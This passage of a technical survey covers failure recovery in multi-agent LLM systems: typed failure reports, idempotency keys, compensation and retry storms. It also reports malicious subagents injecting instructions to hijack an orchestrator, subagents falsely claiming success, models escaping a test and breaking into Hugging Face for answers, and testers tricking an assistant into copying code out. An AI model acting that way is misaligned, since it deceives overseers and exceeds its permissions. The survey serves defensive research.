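A subagent can make its failures clearer by choosing the reason from a fixed list. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) use such typed reports in *Kaer* mainly for security, because a malicious subagent can hide instructions in a free-text explanation and so take control of the orchestrator's next plan.

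Kaer works as follows:

1. Each subagent ends its subtask with a "close-out" that reports success or failure. A failure report names one or more conditions from the list.
2. A gateway between the subagents and their tools adds conditions of its own when it blocks a call, when a tool fails, or when no close-out arrives in time. If any condition is on record, the subtask counts as failed.
3. The planner receives the conditions and some suggested repairs, but no text written by the subagent. It can change unfinished work using only seven operations, such as running a subtask again or assigning it to another agent.

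The gateway can report an error that a subagent leaves out. It also blocks new tool calls from a subagent whose subtask has ended, much as fencing does.

A program can act on a typed report without asking a model to interpret it. If a subagent writes "there was a problem with the bank", the orchestrator has to guess whether to try again, find another route or ask for access. If the report is "access denied", the orchestrator can rule out simply repeating the request. But Kaer's list covers only why a subtask failed, not what the subtask did before failing, so some of the list's suggestions would be unsafe for payments.

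| Reported condition | Kaer's first suggestion | What the orchestrator should do about a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault, such as a rate limit, timeout or server error | Run the subtask again | Retry after a clear refusal. After a timeout, reuse the original idempotency key or find out what happened. |
| Access denied | Try another route | Confirm that no earlier request succeeded before using another route |
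| No close-out within the time limit | Run the subtask again | Check for a completed or pending payment first |
| Time or call limit reached | Run the subtask again | Find out which steps finished and continue from there |

A list of side effects should therefore distinguish between "not sent", "refused", "confirmed" and "unknown". The report should also include the request's reference number and idempotency key. Kaer gives a subagent its own earlier progress reports when it repeats a subtask, but doesn't give them to a replacement agent. For payments, the replacement would need at least the reference number and the key.

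To test the design, Mallick and colleagues created 14 tasks with obstacles that appeared only during the work, such as a broken document reader. They compared Kaer using typed reports with a version that passed free-text explanations to the planner.

| Model | Tasks completed, typed | Tasks completed, free text | Attacks blocked, typed | Attacks blocked, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% | 74.3% | 92.3% | 75.7% |
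| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% | 60.0% | 88.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.4% | 51.4% | 79.9% | 72.3% |

Typed reports blocked more attacks with every model, but two of the three models completed fewer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate fell slightly when an agent or tool was unreliable (to 92%, down from 96%) and more when the necessary steps became clear only during the work (to 44%, down from 64%). In some of the latter cases, the planner needed to know where to find missing data, but none of the listed conditions could specify a location.

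Where malicious subagents are unlikely, a report may work better if it uses fixed fields for decisions about side effects and free text for other details. Harness code could then block an unsafe retry even if the subagent recommends it in the free text.

### Repairing only the affected work

Rerunning the whole job after a subtask fails repeats the parts that worked. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by working out what each subtask should produce, what conditions its result must meet and which later subtasks will use it. During the job, the software marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unestablished.

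One of their examples is a family trip with a $3,000 budget. A subagent returns an incomplete list of transport and accommodation options, although it had everything it needed. Dittany asks for the list again and keeps the chosen route. The resulting plan costs $3,600, with $2,880 for accommodation and $720 for transport. No accommodation on the list is both suitable and cheap enough, so choosing from it again can't help. Dittany adds a new accommodation search, finds a $1,980 option and keeps the transport, which brings the total to $2,700.

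If a repair changes a result, Dittany also rechecks later work that depended on it. In the invoice job, this approach could keep a confirmed payment and repeat only a failed receipt, whereas restarting the whole job could pay the supplier again.

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks across 30 applications, using DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Recovery method | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
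| No added recovery | 58.01% |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later work | 58.21% |
| Try again with written feedback on the last attempt | 63.48% |
| Dittany, correcting individual actions only | 52.54% |
| Dittany, revising the plan only | 69.17% |
| Dittany, both kinds of repair | 84.76% |

Repeating work from a checkpoint barely helped, and correcting single actions without revising the plan did worse than no added recovery. The full system used about 18% more tokens than the applications did on their own. Its advantage may depend partly on how well it fits each application, since developers can supply their own checks and repair templates. Accuracy improved in 24 of the 30 applications and fell in four.

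Detection errors matter more when an action has side effects. Dittany missed about 21% of the runs that contained a failure. It also reported a failure in 499 of 4,012 runs that had none, or about 12%. An unnecessary repair may be harmless in a travel plan but could duplicate a payment.

Sun and colleagues also warn that software may be unable to verify a result or continue the work when there are effects it can't observe. A payment with an unknown outcome should therefore stay "unestablished".

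### Checking the subagent's claim

How well an independent check catches false reports depends on what the checker can see. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their jobs, using records of the conversations and tool calls. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

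The language-model judges tended to accept confident claims. Removing the agent's closing message improved the best judge only slightly. Simple statistical classifiers, trained on labelled examples of the agents' wording, scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When Advani set the classifier to flag 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of false successes, while the best language-model judge caught 13%.

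Half of the classifier's flags were still false alarms. If 1,000 apparently successful payment jobs include 70 false successes, a checker with the same performance would flag 100 jobs, catching about 50 of the false successes and missing about 20. The other 50 flagged jobs would have succeeded. Paying all 100 again would create at least 50 duplicate payments, whereas querying the bank about them would create none. The classifier also needs training data from similar jobs, because its score fell to 0.67–0.69 when Advani trained it on airline jobs and tested it on retail jobs, or the reverse.

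Mallick and colleagues got better results with a language model that compared each subagent's output with its instruction. When the malicious subagent always reported success, the check reduced the number of successful attacks by about three-quarters with the two GPT models and five-sixths with DeepSeek. It also raised the number of ordinary tasks DeepSeek completed from 29 to 38 out of 70, because DeepSeek's subagents often claimed success when their output contained errors.

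This check is useful when a subagent says "Done" but doesn't provide the list it was asked for. It is weaker evidence for a claim such as "Paid $200 to the supplier, reference 88213", because a false claim can have the right form. The checker has to look up the payment in the bank's records, using read-only access. It should also compare the recipient and invoice number with the user's original request, because the orchestrator's instruction may name the wrong supplier.

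### Giving the job to another subagent

A second subagent can help if the first one crashed or had a temporary problem. In Kaer, rerunning the subtask usually fixed this kind of failure. Rerunning worked less often when information was missing, and agents sometimes kept reporting the same problem until the system reached its repair limit.

For a lookup, a second answer adds the most evidence when it comes from a different source. For *The Night We Met*, ten subagents given the same mistaken instruction could all return the song's release year. A different model may also catch a misreading. If two subagents each misread 5% of invoices and their errors are independent, both misread the same invoice 0.25% of the time. If all their errors come from unclear digits that mislead both, they are both wrong 5% of the time, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal the errors.

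If an orchestrator asks a second subagent to repeat a payment without the original idempotency key, that is an unprotected retry. Even if the second payment succeeds, the orchestrator still doesn't know whether the first one did. It should instead ask the second subagent to investigate the first payment, without giving it permission to make another.

### What these experiments don't measure

Most of these studies score the quality of an answer or the state at the end of a task, so they provide little direct evidence about duplicate side effects. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates orchestrators on 400 task samples, including web research and long reports. It measures accuracy, speed, cost and the quality of the orchestrator's decisions, but not how many times an action took effect.

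Kaer's tests come closer, because some of them check whether an agent deleted a database collection or locked a database. They also record every tool call. But a task counts as complete if its final output or state is correct, so a run with a double payment followed by a refund can still pass.

Tools that inject faults are starting to cover more of the path between agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes *AgentChaos*, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues that alters the responses agents receive from language models. This can imitate a faulty reply from a model, but it differs from losing a bank's reply after the money has moved. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces the similarly named AgentChaosBench, which has 275 runs across five systems. Its faults include slow communication between agents and tasks sent to the wrong agent. It tests whether diagnostic software can identify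 and locate a fault, not whether an orchestrator recovers without repeating a side effect.

Limbo records every effect, but it tests one agent at a time. A more direct test would put a subagent between Limbo's services and the agent that decides whether to retry. Researchers could then compare how many duplicates and omissions occur when the deciding agent gets free-text reports, typed reports or direct access to the services' records.

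## What fault tests show about recovery software built for agents

Agents often create duplicates even when they check first, so several research teams have built software that handles part of the recovery. Some designs undo finished steps after a failure. Others hold back risky actions until the rest of the job has succeeded, or keep a record to compare with the service's own.

### Undoing finished steps

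SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, applies the saga to teams of agents. Outside the model's context, it stores the job's data, a log of every operation with its inputs, outputs and reasons, and the dependencies between operations. A dependency can have a condition, such as sending the receipt only if the payment and the accounts entry both succeeded. Separate agents with short contexts check the results. If a check fails, SagaLLM compensates for the affected steps and replans that part of the job.

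Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four scheduling problems. In one, friends have to reach a wedding, and at 1 p.m. a traffic accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, working alone, produced a plan that had a driver leave for the airport just after 1 p.m., although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An orchestrator that lost track of a completed payment would pay twice. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent such errors by keeping completed actions fixed while the agents replan.

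The evidence that SagaLLM works is weak. Chang and Geng give no success rates for it, only ratings such as "full" and "guaranteed". They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but their results include a schedule from OpenAI's o1 in which everyone arrives on time. The disruptions were events in the test scenarios, and no booking request timed out, so the tests don't show what SagaLLM does after a silent failure.

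Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for relying on a language model to write the code that carries out the plan, to choose each compensation and to work out its inputs. Their alternative, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), moves most of the recovery into ordinary code:

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes a "pending" entry in a log. Afterwards it marks the entry as completed or failed.
2. If an error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries the call again.
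3. If that doesn't work, it asks a model to suggest another tool.
4. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed actions in reverse order. It then adds a report to the agent's context, so the agent can see what RAC has undone.

A developer can specify which tool reverses another tool's action. A tool's provider can also publish this in the tool's description, using an extension that Perera and colleagues propose to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If neither has done so, RAC uses a model to find the right compensation. The tests used this method by default, so most of the results come from a version that still depended on a model.

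The hardest test was a group booking. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs, and SagaLLM did so in one. An ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods. A version of RAC with hand-written compensations succeeded in all 21 of its runs on other problems, but Perera and colleagues report no group-booking results for it.

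SagaLLM may also have been at a disadvantage because its published code didn't run, and Perera and colleagues had to repair it without help from its developers. In an extra test without limits, SagaLLM was given a scheduling problem that had no solution. It replanned ten times and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped.

Here too, a system can have a high success rate while leaving most jobs undone. The benchmark, which uses simulated telecom jobs, counts a job as a success if the agent completes it, or if the agent declines it and leaves no side effects. SagaLLM had a success rate of 100% but completed only 2% of the jobs, while RAC scored 99% on both measures.

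Step 2 is RAC's weak point after a silent failure because the published algorithm doesn't check whether the action took effect before trying again. Suppose the bank pays the $200 invoice but the reply gets lost. If RAC treats the timeout as temporary, it may pay the invoice again. A later rollback might then refund only the second payment, because the log shows the first as failed.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

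No compensation can unsend an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe software that delays such actions until the rest of the job has settled. A developer gives each tool an adapter, a small piece of code that assigns it to a class:

- **Reversible** actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, run at once and come with a compensation.
- **Bufferable** actions, such as changes to local files, wait in a private area until the end.
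- **Irreversible** actions, such as emails and money transfers, wait at a gate. The agent receives a message that the action is queued.

Atomix groups actions that must succeed together into a transaction. Before Atomix releases the waiting actions, the orchestrator must seal the transaction, which means that every call has returned or stopped and nobody can add more. Atomix also waits until no earlier work can still affect the same resources, and checks that the information the agent relied on hasn't changed. If a step fails, Atomix discards the waiting actions and compensates for the reversible ones that have already run.

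In the invoice job, the payment would wait until the accounting system had accepted the invoice. But the agent wouldn't get the bank's reference number while the payment was waiting, so any step that needed the number would have to go in a later transaction.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with a real email and webhook receiver. In 500 trials per method, something went wrong before the job ended, so the message should not have been sent.

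| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No recovery software | 500 |
| Saga with compensations | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Two other methods that held the email back also sent none. In a matching set of jobs that succeeded, every method delivered all 500 messages. Holding an action back therefore works if the developer has classified it correctly. The count excludes cases where the service acted before the adapter recorded the call. The test software logged those cases separately.

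Atomix had a smaller advantage in ordinary fault recovery. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly and the checkpoint method completed 53%. With 30 tasks per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. The other six methods each completed 7% or less cleanly.

The gate controls only when a request leaves. If the bank pays after the gate opens and its reply gets lost, the outcome is as ambiguous as before. Atomix retries a limited number of times, which is safe only if the bank recognises a repeat. Several of its adapters build idempotency keys from the transaction's position in a sequence. That position changes when a failed transaction restarts, so the key can't link the new attempt to the old one. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim exactly-once effects after a crash.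 They also point out that if Atomix releases two irreversible actions and the second fails, it can't take back the first.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, use a similar design with stricter rules for crashes. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it examines the whole job. For example, it can block a chat message based on a log that contained a secret key, even if the message doesn't quote the key. After a crash, it follows these rules:

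- An action still waiting in the outbox stays there, and a cancelled action stays cancelled.
- Cordon doesn't resend an action that it has already sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.
- Without that evidence, it records the destination, the history of the content and the last known status, so that someone can audit the action or compensate for it.
- If a crash interrupts a running command partway through, a person has to review it.

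Cordon therefore halts if a payment's outcome is unknown, while Atomix and RAC may retry. Halting is safer if the bank doesn't accept keys, but Chen and colleagues report no test in which the reply to a released action was lost. Their main test used 45 jobs that would break a security policy, for example by leaking a secret. Cordon stopped all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. In 15 trials of undoing file changes, the job could continue every time after Cordon undid them, but only 12 times after a Git reset and cleanup.

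### Rewinding the agent but not the world

Restoring a checkpoint returns an agent to an earlier point in its work. Suppose the orchestrator saves a checkpoint, pays an invoice and then fails to send the receipt. Restoring the checkpoint removes the error from its context, but it also removes the record of the payment, so the orchestrator pays the invoice again.

This is why the checkpoint method sent 200 messages in the email test, all in trials with a failed tool or a timeout, where replaying the job repeated the send. The method looked almost as good as Atomix in the customer-service test. But in a simulation that combined faults, competing agents and a confirmation message that nobody could retract, 25% of the checkpoint method's runs were free of errors at the higher fault rate, compared with 65% for Atomix.

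Rewinding can still help if the effects are undone too. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) built a data analysis agent around what they call semantic atomicity. A sequence of model calls, tool calls and file changes counts as one unit, and its effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed. If they don't, the system rolls back or compensates for the effects it can recover. The agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. When validation fails, the system removes the attempt from the agent's memory and workspace before trying again.

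On one group of tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with this method and 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in its memory and workspace. But the tasks involved only files that the system controlled, so it could discard a failed attempt's effects along with the memory of it. The word "recoverable" in the definition excludes a payment that nobody can get back. The validation combines execution errors and a model's review with a measure of how much the evidence changes a small language model's confidence in a decision, but it wouldn't show whether a bank had acted.

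An orchestrator that rewinds a subagent should therefore carry forward a list of the side effects that the subagent completed or left unresolved, with their keys and reference numbers. RAC does part of this by telling the agent what RAC has undone. The orchestrator has to store the list outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint will erase it.

### Preventing duplicates without learning what happened

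Software can prevent every duplicate and still leave the orchestrator unable to tell whether the bank has paid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separates the two problems by testing a runtime with and without some of its parts. The full version works like this:

1. It checks that the action has permission.
2. It reserves the action in a ledger, a lasting record of each planned action and its status, and marks it as in flight.
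3. It sends the request with an idempotency key, which the service enforces.
4. It saves evidence of the result and marks the action as complete.
5. After a crash, it compares unfinished entries with the service's records, a process called reconciliation. If the records don't settle what happened, the entry stays open.

Xu injected ten kinds of fault, which the table describes in terms of the invoice.

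| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Invalid permission | The approval for the payment is missing or out of date |
| Crash after reservation | The runtime records the planned payment and crashes |
| Crash before the effect | The runtime marks the payment as in flight and crashes before the bank pays |
| Lost or delayed reply | The bank pays, but its reply arrives late or not at all |
| Crash after the effect | The bank pays, and the runtime crashes before completing the ledger entry |
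| Evidence failure | A storage error prevents the runtime from saving evidence of the payment |
| Ledger failure | The bank pays, but the runtime can't mark the entry as complete |
| Interruption | The runtime pauses or stops during the job |
| Replay | The same request arrives again |
| Tampering | Someone alters the saved evidence |

The tests ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The trials replayed 96 saved language model responses, so no model reacted to the faults. The service was a local database that could add an alert, update a ticket or change the state of a case. A separate log recorded every effect.

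Three simpler runtimes had no reservations, keys or reconciliation. The table compares them with the full version on each platform.

| Runtime | Repeated effects after crashes and replays | Outcome still ambiguous after a crash that followed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each simpler runtime | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

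Without reconciliation, the runtime never repeated an action, but it also never established what had happened. The key prevents the service from acting twice, but it doesn't update the runtime's ledger. If the runtime crashes just after the bank pays, the ledger still shows the payment as in flight, and the orchestrator can't determine whether to send the receipt or release the budget. A good ledger can't replace the key either, because it doesn't stop the network from delivering a request twice.

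Removing the ledger instead caused no duplicates, but all 170 effects in that comparison lacked a completed entry. Successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. This version also lacked several related features, so Xu can't attribute the difference to any single missing feature.

Resending the request with the same key can solve both problems if the service returns the original result, as some do. Xu's runtime instead reports a repeated request for an unfinished action as ambiguous. Resending would also be wrong if the orchestrator had abandoned the job, because the bank would pay if the first request had never arrived. The orchestrator then needs a way to check the payment's status without requesting payment.

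Xu later ran separate trials for lost and delayed replies because there was no proof that those faults had occurred in the first set. The simpler runtimes repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials, and the full runtime in none. The other 34 trials of the simpler runtimes all involved a conditional write, so the service refused the second request. Without reconciliation, the outcome was again ambiguous in every trial that produced a result.

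Reconciliation was easy in these tests because each reply was lost or delayed after the service had acted, and the runtime could read the service's records directly. It would be harder with a bank whose payment list is delayed, or with a request still in flight, which Li's guard couldn't detect.

### The cost of insisting on a record

The full runtime had about one-seventh the throughput of the simplest one. Throughput fell from 20.6 to 3.0 operations per second on Windows, where the software wrote to a USB drive, and from 319 to 42 on Linux. A typical action needed four more database transactions and about 10 kilobytes more storage.

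That would be a serious problem for a busy payment processor, but probably not for most orchestrators. The median operation on Windows took about 91 milliseconds longer, which is little for a subagent task that takes a minute. At the 95th percentile, the difference was 1.3 seconds.

Refusing to finish without evidence caused a different problem. When Xu injected errors into the step that saves evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The runtime saves this evidence after the service has acted, so it can refuse to mark a payment as complete even though the payment went through correctly. That payment then stays on the list of problems. In 25 trials, the service acted exactly once under both the simplest and the full runtime, but only the simplest runtime finished the job.

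Refusing *before* an action added much less overhead. Checking permission first blocked all 100 unauthorised actions, and a simple runtime with this check was no slower than one without it. Reserving the action first also makes storage failures easier to handle. If the orchestrator can't record a planned payment, it can decline to send the request, so the payment definitely wasn't made. If it can record the plan but not the later evidence, it can keep the entry open and check with the bank once storage works again. Xu's results don't show how often storage fails in practice, so they can't establish whether the extra safety is worth the interruptions.

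### What each design needs from the service

None of these designs can recover every payment without help from the bank. The table also includes the wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues.

| Design | What it needs from the service | What it does if the reply to a payment gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A compensation for each step | Compensates after a detected failure, with no specific rule for an unknown outcome |
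| RAC | A tool that undoes each action | Retries if the error looks temporary, otherwise looks for another tool or rolls back |
| Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper | A reliable read-back, and preferably keys | Checks, then retries if the payment seems to be missing |
| Atomix | Compensations for reversible actions, and keys for safe retries | Retries a limited number of times, then stops and records the failure |
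| Cordon | Evidence that an earlier attempt didn't complete, if it is to resend | Leaves the payment for audit or compensation |
| Agentic Transaction | Effects that it can discard or reverse | Has no specific rule for an unknown outcome |
| Xu's runtime | Enforced keys and a way to look up past actions | Looks up the payment and leaves it open if the answer is unclear |

Almost all of the evidence comes from the people who built the software. The exception is SagaLLM, which Perera and colleagues tested as a competitor to their own system. The same team often built the comparison methods as well. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote simplified versions of other approaches, and Xu compared the full runtime only with reduced versions of itself.

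The teams also did not test recovery against live commercial services, such as a working bank. Atomix came closest, with a real message receiver and some tests on self-hosted websites and virtual machines.

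## What deployed systems and their documentation show

Most of the tests so far put one fault into one short job. A deployed orchestrator may make hundreds of writes through several layers of software, so even a rare fault has many chances to cause harm.

Suppose a job consists of 100 payments, and each has a 1% chance of a late commit. If the agent duplicates 56% of those, as the frontier models did in Li's tests, each payment has a 0.56% chance of going out twice. The chance of at least one duplicate in the job is

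1 − 0.9944¹⁰⁰ ≈ 43%

If only one payment in a thousand commits late, the chance falls to about 5%.

These figures assume that late commits happen independently, but a backlog at the bank would probably delay many payments at once. In an extreme case, one job in 100 runs into a backlog that delays all its payments and causes about 56 duplicates, while the other 99 jobs have no delays and no duplicates. The average is still 0.56 duplicates per job.

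### When every layer retries

Retries at different layers also multiply. Suppose the orchestrator launches up to three subagents for one invoice, each subagent's harness tries the payment tool up to three times, and the library the tool uses to contact the bank sends each request up to three times. The bank can then receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to pay $200.

An idempotency key covers only the retries below the layer that creates it. If the bank enforces keys, the worst case depends on where the key comes from:

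| Where the software creates the key | Most payments the bank can make | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 27 | $5,400 |
| In the library, once per call from the harness | 9 | $1,800 |
| In the harness, once per subagent's tool call | 3 | $600 |
| In the orchestrator, once per invoice | 1 | $200 |

Retries at several layers can overload a service even when repeating a request is otherwise harmless. An engineer's account on DZone describes an inventory service whose slowest responses went from 200 milliseconds to about 1.2 seconds. The software that called it timed out and tried three times, and the layer above retried those attempts. One user click became 9 to 27 calls to the service, which led to a partial outage.

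Load from retries grows quickly with the number of layers. Nextpoint, summarising advice from Amazon, puts the load for five layers with three retries each at 243 times normal. That figure is 3⁵, which counts three attempts per layer, including the first. Three retries after a first attempt would multiply the load by 4⁵, or 1,024.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a retry storm, a service slows down, its callers time out and retry, and the extra requests slow it down further. This can continue after the original problem is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure.

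*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and clients that send 9.5. A client gives up on a request after 9 seconds and retries up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5, but 600 seconds later the queue is still full.

This happens because a new request waits about 10 seconds when 100 are already queued, so its client times out and sends another copy just before the server reaches the original. The server still processes the abandoned requests. With three retries each, 9.5 new requests a second can become 38 in total. Reducing the new requests to 8 a second let the simulated server recover quickly.

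Alvaro and colleagues don't model side effects, but these are serious for payments. Overload causes late commits and retries at the same time, and together they create duplicate payments. Without idempotency keys, the server in this example could pay one invoice four times.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) traces metastable failures to components that each behave sensibly on their own. A client retries to get its own request through, and a server answers every request it receives. Each component's response makes the other's problem worse. An orchestrator could create a similar loop if it replaced subagents that were slow because the model provider was overloaded, since every replacement would send the provider more requests.

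In their model, waiting longer after each failure removes the danger, but limiting the number of retries doesn't. Having the server handle first attempts before retries can also work, without the extra delay.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Latent bugs and engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations, triggered about 45% of the failures, and load spikes triggered about 35%. In over 55% of cases, recovery involved shedding load, for example by throttling or dropping requests. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable.

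Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days. An idempotency key that a service keeps for only 24 hours would expire during an outage that long.

The sample covers only failures serious enough for a public report, and Huang and colleagues often had to judge from incomplete descriptions. The sample shows that retries can keep a large system down for hours, but not how often this happens. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites another study, RetryGuard, in which default retry settings could push resource use above 1,000% of normal.

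### What the usual remedies do for a payment

Amazon relies on timeouts, retries and backoff to handle failures, according to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. Backoff means waiting longer before each new attempt. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that thousands of callers don't all retry at once.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of all traffic. If 100 requests a second are failing and each caller makes three attempts, the service receives 300 requests a second. A budget of one retry for every ten first attempts reduces that to 110. A token bucket is a common way to enforce this limit. Each retry uses a token, and when the tokens run out, retries can continue only at a fixed slow rate.

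A circuit breaker stops calls to a service for a while after many have failed. According to Nextpoint, Amazon prefers token buckets because a circuit breaker switches a system between two modes of behaviour and is hard to test.

All of these were designed to control load, and they are much less effective against duplicates:

| Remedy | Effect on load | Effect on duplicate payments |
|---|---|---|
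| Backoff | Spaces out one caller's attempts | Helps only if a read-back follows a wait long enough for the first request to finish |
| Jitter | Spreads out attempts by different callers | None |
| Retry budget | Limits the total number of retries | Fewer duplicates, though one retry is enough to pay twice |
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls while a service is failing | Postpones retries until the service recovers |
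| Retrying at one layer only | Stops retries from multiplying | Cuts the worst case in the invoice example from 27 payments to 3 |
| Load shedding | The service refuses some requests | A clear refusal before any work begins makes a retry safe |

With backoff waits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, all six retries go out within 63 seconds, while a payment that takes 90 seconds is still being processed. A circuit breaker that blocks every call to the bank also blocks the read-back that the orchestrator needs, so it makes sense to apply it to payments and queries separately.

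AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises developers to work out the best layer for retries and to use them with idempotent services. For a lookup, the best layer may be the library closest to the network, because it can retry without involving the model. By the end-to-end argument, the orchestrator should decide whether to retry a payment that isn't idempotent, because the library can't detect whether another subagent has already sent it.

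### Retry bugs in ordinary software

Even experienced programmers get retries wrong. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) studied 70 confirmed retry bugs in eight widely used open-source applications for storing and processing data. The bugs fell almost evenly into three groups.

| What the code got wrong | Share of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
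| Whether to retry | 36% | Hadoop retried after permission errors, which a retry can't fix |
| When and how many times to retry | 33% | A negative value in a settings file made HDFS retry forever |
| How to carry out the retry | 31% | In Spark, an abandoned piece of work and its replacement updated the same record |

Some of the bugs would prevent a safe abort. When a user cancelled an analytics job in Elasticsearch, one component treated the cancellation as a temporary error and kept trying to save the results. Hive had a similar bug that put cancelled tasks back in the queue as if they had failed. An orchestrator whose harness had this bug could cancel a payment task and then launch it again.

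The Spark bug involved orphans, stages that may still be running after Spark has replaced them. Spark divides a job into stages, and if one doesn't respond in time, Spark labels it a "zombie" and starts the stage again. Because both copies used the same identifier, their updates corrupted the table that tracks running tasks, and jobs got stuck.

The orchestrator therefore needs a separate identifier for each subagent, such as a fencing token, as well as a stable idempotency key. Without the separate identifier, it cannot distinguish a late report by the first subagent from one by its replacement.

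Retry rules also go out of date. After an upgrade, a library that HBase depended on began to return a new temporary error, and for more than a year HBase did not retry when it received that error. An agent's tools can change in the same way, so a rule that treats a particular error message as proof that nothing happened may become wrong.

Ordinary testing rarely finds these bugs. Close to 10% of the applications' unit tests ran code that could retry, but only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests injected a temporary error. Stoica and colleagues built a tool that adds such errors to existing tests and uses GPT-4 to help find retry code. It found more than 100 previously unknown bugs.

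The 70 bugs came from a keyword search of issue trackers, and Stoica and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to other software. The percentages are shares of these known bugs, so they don't show how often retries go wrong.

### Incidents involving agents

An accounting agent at a global financial services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec covered it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

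*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent assigned to reconcile anomalies in a company's ledger, with direct read and write access to the billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted null, a damaged entry where a value should have been, the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive calls and disrupting live transactions.

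The tool returned an error message, so this failure was not silent, but the agent had no limit to stop it. Churchill recommends checking a budget before every paid call, and halting and alerting a person if the next call would exceed it. The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill below $700, while a spending report the next day would have come too late to reduce it.

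A budget would do less to prevent duplicates. A second $200 payment is a single call, and a daily limit high enough for the company's normal business would allow it.

Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026) describes repeated writes after a timeout. When a reply is slow, the software running the agent repeats a step that has already succeeded, and somebody then has to find the duplicate and undo it by hand. Vishnuvardhan Reddy Kaithapuram, who wrote the article and builds agents at Amazon Advertising, says these failures have taken more time than the model's wrong answers.

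This is a firsthand report that the problem occurs outside simulations, but Foojay's article describes a general pattern and gives no dates, amounts or count of duplicates.

Most of the other agent incidents in the news had different causes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers several in which models escaped test environments. In one, two OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity challenge exploited an unknown vulnerability and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers. Pogorelec describes a security test in which Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise, and the assistant copied sensitive code to an outside account.

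| Incident | What started it | Was it unclear whether an action had taken effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent's 15,000 calls | A tool returned an error | No |
| The 54 identical calls that Shaikh and colleagues describe | The agent repeated a successful call without making progress | No |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | A vulnerability gave the models a way out of the test | No |
| Mandiant's test of an assistant | The testers deceived it | No |
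| Repeated writes at Amazon Advertising | A slow reply looked like a failure | Yes |

The remedies differ too. Better access controls might have stopped the assistant from copying the code, but an authorised agent could still pay a real invoice twice. An idempotency key would prevent the second payment but not the copying.

### Why incident reports miss duplicates

The table above includes only incidents that people noticed and reported, so it doesn't show that ambiguity causes one incident in five. A $50,000 bill is hard to miss, but a duplicate $200 payment may look like two ordinary payments. The agent has usually reported success, and the supplier may not mention the extra money. The duplicate may go unnoticed until an audit, and even then the company has little reason to report it publicly.

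If the press reports 20 duplicate payments by agents in a year, there may have been only 20, or 1,000 of which one in 50 became public. The reports also don't show how many payments the agents made in total, and 20 duplicates would be alarming among 10,000 payments but much less so among 10 million.

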